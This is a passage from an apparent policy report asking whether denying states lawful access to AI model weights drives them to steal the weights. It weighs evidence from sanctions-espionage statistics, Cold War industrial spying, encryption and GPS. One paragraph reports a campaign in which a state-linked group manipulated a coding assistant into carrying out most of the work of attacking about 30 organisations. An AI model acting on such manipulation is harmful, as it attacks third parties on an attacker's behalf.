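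There is no good public evidence that prosecution, sanctions or listing has deterred anyone from stealing model weights. The Ding verdicts and the October sanctions are too recent to judge, and nobody has published a count of attempted thefts before and after them. The 2015 agreement between the United States and China on commercial hacking, which followed a threat of sanctions, suggests that such pressure can work, at least for a time.

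Penalties would need to be large to offset the loss of a lawful alternative. In the earlier example, the expected penalty had to rise from 5 to 14. If the United States can trace and punish one theft in four, the penalty itself must rise from 20 to 56. Better attribution could achieve the same increase, since a penalty of 20 would be enough if officials could trace and punish seven thefts in ten.

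How well designation deters theft also depends on how quickly it comes. The State Department sanctioned Zhisuan almost three and a half years after Ding's last upload, whereas a stolen model might be ahead of its Chinese competitors for only a few months. A company that hopes to sell abroad or attract foreign investors may still fear a punishment that comes years later, but an intelligence service that wants the model for one urgent operation has much less reason to.

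## What states denied a technology have done

The argument's fourth premise is that a state puts more effort into stealing something once it has lost a lawful way to get it. Nobody can test this directly for model weights, because there is no public count of attempted thefts before and after an export control, so the evidence has to come from other technologies. It has to show that states spied more because of an embargo, since states spy even on countries that sell them almost anything.

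### Export sanctions and recorded cyber espionage

The closest statistical test is Yoo and Lee's *An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage* (2026), which examined pairs of states across the world for every year from 2001 to 2020. It treated each direction separately, so Iran spying on the United States is a different case from the United States spying on Iran. The main model uses 711,044 of the resulting 747,716 cases. The spying data come from the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset, a catalogue of state-sponsored operations, and the sanctions data come from the Global Sanctions Database.

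Governments impose export sanctions on states they already distrust, and those states would probably spy on them anyway. Yoo and Lee tried to account for this in two stages. They first predicted which pairs of states would have export sanctions in a given year, based on sanctions in the previous year, how similarly the two states voted at the United Nations, their relative dependence on trade with each other, and how democratic they were. The residual, which is the difference between this prediction and what happened, contains whatever the prediction missed, such as a diplomatic crisis.

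They then estimated the number of espionage incidents from the sanctions, the residual and other likely causes, including earlier spying, the spying state's cyber capacity, armed conflict and strategic rivalry. The residual did not help to predict the spying, as it should have if a hidden factor had produced both the sanctions and the spying.

In the main model, the coefficient for export sanctions is 0.927, with a standard error of 0.383. Because the model is logarithmic, this means about 2.53 times (e^0.927) as many expected incidents against the state that imposed the sanctions, an increase of 153 per cent. A pair that would otherwise produce one recorded incident every five years would produce one about every two years. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 19 per cent to about 435 per cent more incidents.

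Strategic rivalry has a coefficient of 4.937, which multiplies the expected number of incidents by about 139. Rivalry therefore predicts spying far better than sanctions do. Both effects appear in all six versions of the model, though the rivalry effect varies a good deal in size.

| Version of the model | Extra incidents under export sanctions | Multiplier for rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 153% | 139 |
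| Without the residual | 158% | 139 |
| Without adjusting for changes from year to year | 122% | 148 |
| Only politically relevant pairs, usually neighbours or pairs with a major power | 187% | 30 |
| A different incident dataset, which includes non-state hackers | 96% | 23 |
| Only cases with complete data | 156% | 102 |

The multiplier of 139 is probably too high. Most pairs of countries, such as Bolivia and Estonia, have little reason to spy on each other, so the effect of rivalry looks very large by comparison. The incident catalogue also grew out of research on rival states, so it may have missed spying between friendly countries. But even a multiplier of 23 is much larger than any effect Yoo and Lee find for sanctions.

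### How far to trust the estimate

The main weakness is that Yoo and Lee did not use fixed effects for pairs of states, which would have compared each pair with itself before and after sanctions. They left them out because of a recognised problem: fixed effects can introduce bias when cause and outcome influence each other over time. Without them, though, the model largely compares different pairs, such as North Korea and the United States with Norway and Chile. The control for rivalry helps, but it only records whether two states are rivals, not how hostile they are, and the most hostile rivals are likely to have both sanctions and espionage.

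The residual was included to detect this kind of problem, but it is not a sensitive test. Its coefficient in the main model is 0.201 with a standard error of 0.741, which is compatible with no hidden factor or a large one. The method also assumes that the variables used only to predict sanctions have no separate effect on spying. That assumption is doubtful for voting at the United Nations, because governments that constantly disagree have reasons to spy on each other whether or not either restricts exports.

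Spying can also lead governments to impose controls. According to Akoto, Katherine Tai, then the US Trade Representative, justified keeping tariffs on China partly as a way to stop cyber theft. Officials reportedly sent the June 2026 letter to Anthropic partly because they suspected that a China-linked group already had access to Mythos. Yoo and Lee counter that governments usually respond to hacking by freezing the assets of particular people or companies, whereas export sanctions serve broader strategic aims. Their argument is reasonable for most of the period they study, but less so for recent American AI policy.

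Both main measures are broader than the question requires. Export sanctions include restrictions other than export controls, and Yoo and Lee say that future research would benefit from data on controls alone. The espionage count includes spying unrelated to technology. The Chinese incidents recorded for 2006 and 2007, for example, include intrusions into the State Department and the computers of members of Congress.

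The recorded incidents exclude undetected spying. If spies were equally likely to be caught everywhere, this would mainly make the estimate less precise. However, a government that has imposed sanctions on a rival may look harder for that rival's hackers and be readier to name them in public. Sanctions would then increase recorded incidents even if the amount of spying stayed the same.

The treatment of China is a particular problem for applying the result to AI. The sanctions database lists China as a target of American export sanctions only from 2017, although the United States had controlled many exports to China long before that. A decade of heavy Chinese spying therefore counts as spying by an unsanctioned state. This error probably makes the estimated effect smaller, but it also means much of the effect must come from other countries.

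Yoo and Lee add two case studies, and the one on North Korea is more convincing. North Korean cyber espionage was rare until 2012. In 2013 the UN Security Council introduced a catch-all restriction on goods with military uses, and Kim Jong Un called for ways to "break through the blockade". Over the next three years North Korean hackers stole plans for the F-15 fighter and documents about nuclear power plants. After the Security Council made the catch-all restriction mandatory in 2016, the hackers broke into a South Korean shipbuilder and stole technology related to delivering nuclear weapons.

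The timing fits, but the nuclear programme could explain both developments. When a state tries to build nuclear missiles, its tests attract sanctions, and it wants other countries' weapons technology whether or not they sanction it. North Korea could not have lawfully bought F-15 plans before 2013 either.

### Chinese firms after the 2007 rule

For China, Yoo and Lee point to 2007, when BIS began to require licences for additional goods if the exporter knew they were meant for military use in China. The first major Chinese theft of technology in their data came in 2008, and hackers later took data on the F-35 fighter and American drones. But Chinese cyber espionage had started to rise in 2006, and Washington would not have sold China the F-35 even under the old rules. Yoo and Lee also cite a trade-magazine report that the Chinese group APT41 stepped up its attacks on American chip companies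 after the United States tightened chip controls in 2022. APT41 had already expanded into high technology by 2013, however, which weakens what would otherwise be the most relevant example for AI.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies how the same 2007 rule affected the companies that lost their supplies. BIS had proposed to restrict 77 categories of goods but dropped 18 after public comments and a review. The paper compares Chinese firms that had imported goods on the final list with firms that had imported only goods BIS had dropped.

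The rule cut the value of affected firms' lawful purchases of the controlled goods from the United States by 89.5 per cent relative to the earlier average. Their purchases from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent, so suppliers elsewhere replaced only part of the loss. Relative to the comparison firms, the affected firms then increased their research spending by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in the related technologies.

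BIS chose the 18 dropped categories based on how useful each product was to the military, how much of it the United States exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found similar results when they matched firms with similar characteristics, which makes it less likely that this selection explains the difference.

This result weakens the idea that denial leads mainly to theft, but it does not exclude theft. Patent applications do not show whether some of the ideas came from a spy, and an intelligence service could have been stealing military designs while private firms did their own research. The response came mainly from firms that the state did not own, which can hire more engineers but cannot normally order an espionage operation.

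A Chinese AI developer facing a new American restriction has a similar choice, but it already trains its own models, so additional research is easier for it than for a company that must learn to make an imported component from scratch. The 2007 result suggests that a ban on supplying frontier models to Chinese companies would increase Chinese research, but it does not show what the Ministry of State Security would do.

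### Similar industries and rivalry

Akoto's *Who spies on whom* (2024) compares pairs of countries. Its main finding is that similarity between industries predicts cyber espionage better than dependence does. Akoto measured how complex each country's products were and found that two countries were significantly less likely to spy on each other the more their products differed. He attributes this to whether the thief can use the stolen information. For example, a stolen wing design is useful to a country that already makes advanced aircraft, but not to one that exports mainly coffee.

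This fits the United States and China, which both have companies that train frontier models, but it may fit other states less well. Using a stolen wing design requires an aircraft industry, while running stolen weights requires only suitable chips and a small, capable team. A state with no AI developer of its own could therefore gain more from stolen weights than from most industrial secrets.

Yoo and Lee included a similar measure of the difference between two economies, and their results only partly support Akoto. In the main model, the coefficient has the sign he would expect (−0.302), but the standard error of 0.228 is too large to rule out no effect. The relationship is statistically significant only in the dataset that includes non-state hackers. Yoo and Lee suggest that private companies may gain the most from a competitor's secrets when their technology is close to the competitor's.

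One of Akoto's examples also shows that theft can happen without an embargo. In 2012 hackers stole trade secrets from SolarWorld, an American maker of solar panels, and Chinese companies then used the stolen designs to develop competing products. China was already building a large solar industry, and its companies' desire to beat SolarWorld in the market was enough of a motive without an American embargo on solar panels.

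Neither of Akoto's trade studies measured what happened after a country lost access to a technology, so his warning that cutting trade with China would make Chinese spying worse is an inference. *International trade and cyber conflict* (Akoto, 2021), the earlier study, gives it some indirect support. It separated trade between different industries, such as oil exchanged for computers, from trade within one industry, such as German cars exchanged for Japanese ones. Trade between different industries was associated with more state-sponsored cyber attacks, and trade within the same industry with fewer.

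This is compatible with the 2024 finding that similar countries spy on each other more, because countries may have similar industries without trading much in those industries' products. If trade within an industry reduces attacks, cutting it off between two rivals would remove a restraint while the rivalry continued. But the 2021 study covers cyber attacks in general, and the effects it finds vary with the share of each kind of trade, so it does not show how much difference an embargo would make.

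Akoto's historical examples are closer to the premise. He notes that Israel secretly sought military technology when it faced arms embargoes in the 1960s. In 1967 France stopped the delivery of 50 Mirage fighters that Israel had ordered, and a Swiss engineer, Alfred Frauenknecht, later secretly passed Israel plans for the aircraft's engine. Israel had been a paying customer and turned to espionage after its supplier refused to deliver, which is the sequence the argument about weights describes. It also had an aircraft industry and an urgent military need. Akoto's other example is South Africa, which covertly acquired nuclear weapons technology while isolated by sanctions in the 1980s. This example is weaker, because hardly any government would have sold South Africa that technology openly.

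A state needs the ability to steal a technology as well as a reason to. *Cyber Conflict as Statecraft* (William Akoto, American University, 2026) argues that sustained cyber operations emerge only after a state has paid large fixed costs and built up technical and organisational skill. China has already done this, so it could respond quickly to a new restriction. India's restricted companies might have just as much reason to want the weights, but that would not give India an experienced hacking unit.

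AI may be making cyber-espionage easier. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a group it attributed to the Chinese state manipulated Anthropic's coding tool into attacking about 30 organisations. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the attackers had to check the model's output because it sometimes included made-up results. Better models would presumably need less checking.

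### East Germany's industrial spies

The best records of spying by a state denied technology come from East Germany. From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, responded by collecting Western industrial secrets on a very large scale, and its electronic index of them survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses this index to measure what the spying achieved.

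The index contains 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that informants delivered between 1968 and 1989. Stasi staff had tagged each piece with keywords, such as "microelectronics" or "metallurgy", which the economists used to assign the pieces to 16 industries. They then compared the amount reaching each industry with later changes in the productivity gap between East and West Germany. They measured productivity as total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and machinery do not explain.

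Industries that received more stolen information closed more of the gap with West Germany. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference) in the flow of information reduced the logarithm of the gap by 6.9 percentage points over three years. Because the Stasi might have targeted industries that were already about to catch up, Glitz and Meyersson also looked only at information from informants who were already active in 1970, and separately at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects. The stolen information had no comparable effect on the gaps between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, as expected if only East Germany received it.

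In the final version of their paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The 2017 version puts East German productivity at roughly 35 per cent of the West German level in 1989, so a loss of that size would have left it at about 30 per cent. On these figures, the spying narrowed the productivity gap but left most of it in place.

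The Stasi's spying focused most on computers and electronics, where it also had the largest effect. West Germany's electronics industry was about 5.2 times as productive as East Germany's in 1989, and according to the 2017 version it would have been 6.6 times as productive without the spying. East Germany stole more than 100,000 items related to the industry but still fell further behind during the period. It was trying to catch up with a technology that kept improving, as a state running a stolen AI model would be.

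The Stasi rated only 2.8 per cent of the information it graded "very valuable", but this material had by far the largest effect on productivity. Average material, which made up most of what the Stasi graded, had no measurable effect. The weights of a leading model would be an unusually clear example of a very valuable item, because a spy would know what the file was for and would not need thousands of other documents to benefit from it.

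Glitz and Meyersson attribute this spying largely to Western restrictions and write that East Germany relied on it increasingly as the embargo tightened under President Reagan. The timing only partly supports this. The annual flow of stolen information fell during much of the 1970s, began rising in 1979 and peaked in 1988. Reagan took office in 1981, so his policy may have sustained the increase but cannot have started it. East Germany's leaders had also decided in the 1970s to make the country a world leader in computing, which would have increased their demand for secrets however strict the embargo was.

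Glitz and Meyersson tested whether stolen technology is worth more when lawful supply is poor. They divided industries into four groups by how much less East Germany imported than West Germany, relative to output. If theft mainly replaces trade, it should have helped most where this gap was largest, but it helped about equally in all four groups. They suggest that secrets were also more useful to factories that could import the machinery needed to apply them, which may have cancelled the effect. Stolen weights are likewise more useful to a country that can import the chips needed to run them, which is one reason why chip controls do not simply make theft more attractive.

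The spying also damaged East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, perhaps because they had stopped inventing what they expected the Stasi to supply. In a *Science* article quoted by OODA Loop, Meyersson described espionage as a way to keep up, not a way to become a world leader. The historian Kristie Macrakis told *Science* that easy access to secrets had discouraged investment in research, and that the attempt to make an advanced memory chip was a fiasco.

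In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics and electronics company, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered the main items between May and September 1988, 18 to 22 months later. Taking that long to steal a particular AI model would make the theft almost useless, because the model's lead over Chinese competitors may last only months. Hackers can work faster than human informants, but they also need time to get in.

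East Germany had advantages that few other states share. The Diplomat points out that its spies spoke the same language as their targets and that its economy had much in common with West Germany's, whereas the Soviet Union often struggled to use what it stole. Western companies have transferred a great deal of technology to China through investment and ordinary business, so espionage may account for less of its progress.

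### Soviet acquisition of embargoed technology

The Soviet Union stole Western technology while it still had lawful ways to get it. CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes a single effort that used published research, ordinary trade and academic exchanges alongside illegal purchases and recruited agents. According to the Congressional Research Service, Soviet officials used scientific agreements with Western countries to get access to new technologies as they emerged from applied research. They also spent scarce foreign currency to buy controlled equipment illegally.

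A central Soviet body, the Military-Industrial Commission, approved lists of technology sought for weapons programmes, and spy agencies and trade officials tried to obtain it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* reports an American estimate that the two main intelligence agencies, the KGB and GRU, obtained about 70 per cent of the most significant military items that Moscow acquired from the West. The ministries that received stolen technology had to report regularly on their progress in using it.

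The embargo was in force throughout, so the Soviet record cannot show how much spying there would have been without one, but there are reasons to think there would have been a lot. According to an American intelligence estimate, released as CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, using Western technology saved the Soviet military a significant part of the cost of its programmes. A state that steals to save money has a reason to steal even things it could buy. The scientific agreements also suggest that spying would have continued, because they gave Soviet collectors a lawful way to get technology and the collectors kept using their other methods too.

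The embargo could still have affected what the Soviets stole. If Soviet factories could buy an ordinary machine tool openly, the KGB could concentrate on the more advanced one that CoCom would not let them have. A control on weights might work the same way. China might move its best spies from, say, an open-weight developer's research notes to the closed model it could not use, and it would not need many new ones.

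*From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* (Kline and Hwang, 2021) reviews decades of research on the Cold War and concludes that export controls delay the transfer of technology but cannot prevent it permanently. It also summarises an influential 1976 Pentagon report, which argued that the United States should control design and manufacturing knowledge more tightly than finished products. Soviet engineers might learn to copy a Western computer if they had one, but if they knew how to make such computers, they could produce them indefinitely.

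Model weights are a finished product, but a thief can copy them without any manufacturing knowledge. The Soviet Union's greatest difficulty was often turning a stolen design into a working factory, and stolen weights don't require that step. The thief still needs chips to run them, but Soviet smuggling suggests that a determined state would get some.

### Encryption in the 1990s

American controls on strong encryption led to a different outcome, because people could get the technology without stealing it. The US government classified it as a munition and restricted its export, fearing adversaries would use it to hide their communications. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the methods spread through academic papers and open-source software while American companies lobbied against the rules. By 2000, the government had lifted most of the restrictions.

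PGP, an email-encryption program, shows why the controls were hard to maintain. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released it for free in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Supporters lawfully exported the source code of a later version as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned to rebuild the program.

Published weights resemble PGP, and a control on them would be no more likely to succeed than export controls on PGP were. The comparison is much less useful for closed weights, because nobody can rebuild a frontier model from a published description alone. A skilled programmer could write strong encryption from such a description, since the methods were designed to remain secure even when everyone knew how they worked.

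The encryption controls are therefore most useful as evidence of how alternatives affect a rival's incentive to steal. Foreign governments had little reason to steal American encryption programs when they could download equivalents or write their own. Strong open-weight models reduce the incentive to steal closed weights in the same way.

Woodward and Rogoyski also conclude that experts who know how to build frontier systems can move to whichever country offers them the best pay and equipment, taking their knowledge with them.

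### Satellite navigation

The Global Positioning System is a closer comparison for access to a running model. Anyone with a receiver could use the American satellites, but the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Other governments responded by building their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski put the total bill for Europe's Galileo, China's BeiDou and the restoration of Russia's GLONASS in the tens of billions of dollars.

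European governments, most of them American allies, paid for a substitute for GPS even though the United States gave them the signal for free, because they could not be sure of keeping it. In June 2026 users in allied countries lost a service they were using, without notice, which gives their governments stronger grounds for concern than European governments had about GPS. Woodward and Rogoyski add that promises of continued access to frontier AI may be even harder to believe, because the private companies that provide it owe legal duties to shareholders and creditors.

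Stealing would have done little to solve Europe's problem, because even with detailed plans of an American satellite, Europe would still have had to build and launch its own network. A model's weights are a file, and a copy can provide the same answers as the original service. A state that loses access to a model is therefore more likely to turn to theft than Europe was when it risked losing GPS.

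Substitutes also take time to build. Galileo began initial services only in December 2016, more than 16 years after the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal. Europe could tolerate the delay because GPS kept working. A state that has already lost access to the best model for finding software flaws has no such fallback while it builds a replacement. China is much closer than most countries to having its own substitutes, so it would probably need months, while others might need many years.

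The navigation precedent suggests that allies denied a technology would build their own version rather than steal it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries such as France and Canada combine guaranteed access, open-weight models and shared regional capacity. American developers could permanently lose customers even if none of these governments tried to steal model weights.

### The 2015 agreement

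The United States has tried to reduce Chinese theft by agreement as well as by restriction. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack to steal intellectual property or support such theft. G20 members accepted a similar rule that year, according to The Strategist's *Economic cyber-espionage* (2025). If recorded theft fell because of the promise, this would show that Beijing can restrain its hackers when it sees an advantage.

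The promise followed several years of pressure. *Shape or Deter?* (Godefrey 2022), a case study by a British government analyst in the CIA's journal, describes how American officials tried to distinguish ordinary intelligence gathering, which they treated as unwelcome but tolerable, from the theft of company secrets for commercial benefit, which they treated as unacceptable. In 2013 the security company Mandiant publicly linked a large hacking group to a unit of the Chinese army, and the Justice Department charged several of the unit's members the next year.

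Chinese cyber espionage against the United States fell significantly in 2016, according to the dataset that Yoo and Lee used. They think the agreement may explain the fall but note that sceptics attribute it to a change of tactics. The dataset includes only incidents that someone detected and made public, so it would show the same fall whether Chinese hackers had stolen less or had become better at hiding.

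Godefrey doubts that the promise was the main cause. Data from private security companies show that Chinese operations against businesses fell both before and after the signing. He thinks the drop probably came from a reorganisation of the hacking units in China's army and its Ministry of State Security. Units that are moving staff and changing commanders may run fewer operations whatever their leaders have promised. The charges and the threat of sanctions could also have caused the early drop, and the public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

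Any improvement did not last. Godefrey finds that China's economic espionage continued, and The Strategist's *Combating the cyber heists that are costing the global economy* reports that governments have been uncovering more cases and larger thefts. Yoo and Lee link the later spying to the new American restrictions that began in 2017. But relations between the two governments were worsening in many ways at once, so the timing does not show that export controls caused the theft to return.

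The agreement is also a poor test of whether lawful access reduces theft, because it did not offer China any new technology. In the payoff model, American pressure raised the expected penalty for stealing but left China's alternatives largely unchanged. If the fall in 2016 was real, Washington achieved it without making technology easier to buy. Nobody has tried promising to supply AI models in return for restraint.

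Such a bargain would have to define which thefts it forbids. Godefrey suggests that Chinese leaders may have felt free to continue economic espionage because they saw it as serving national industrial goals rather than particular companies' profits. American officials had encouraged a similar distinction. After hackers took the records of at least four million federal employees in 2014, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did", since the United States would have done the same given the chance.

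This distinction creates a difficulty for a government that designates weights. Stealing a model that is only a valuable commercial product looks like the conduct the 2015 agreement was meant to stop, but if Washington officially treats the model as a national security asset, Beijing can describe the theft as ordinary intelligence gathering, which the agreement did not prohibit. A new agreement could avoid this by naming model weights, but both governments would have to give up a target that their intelligence services may want.
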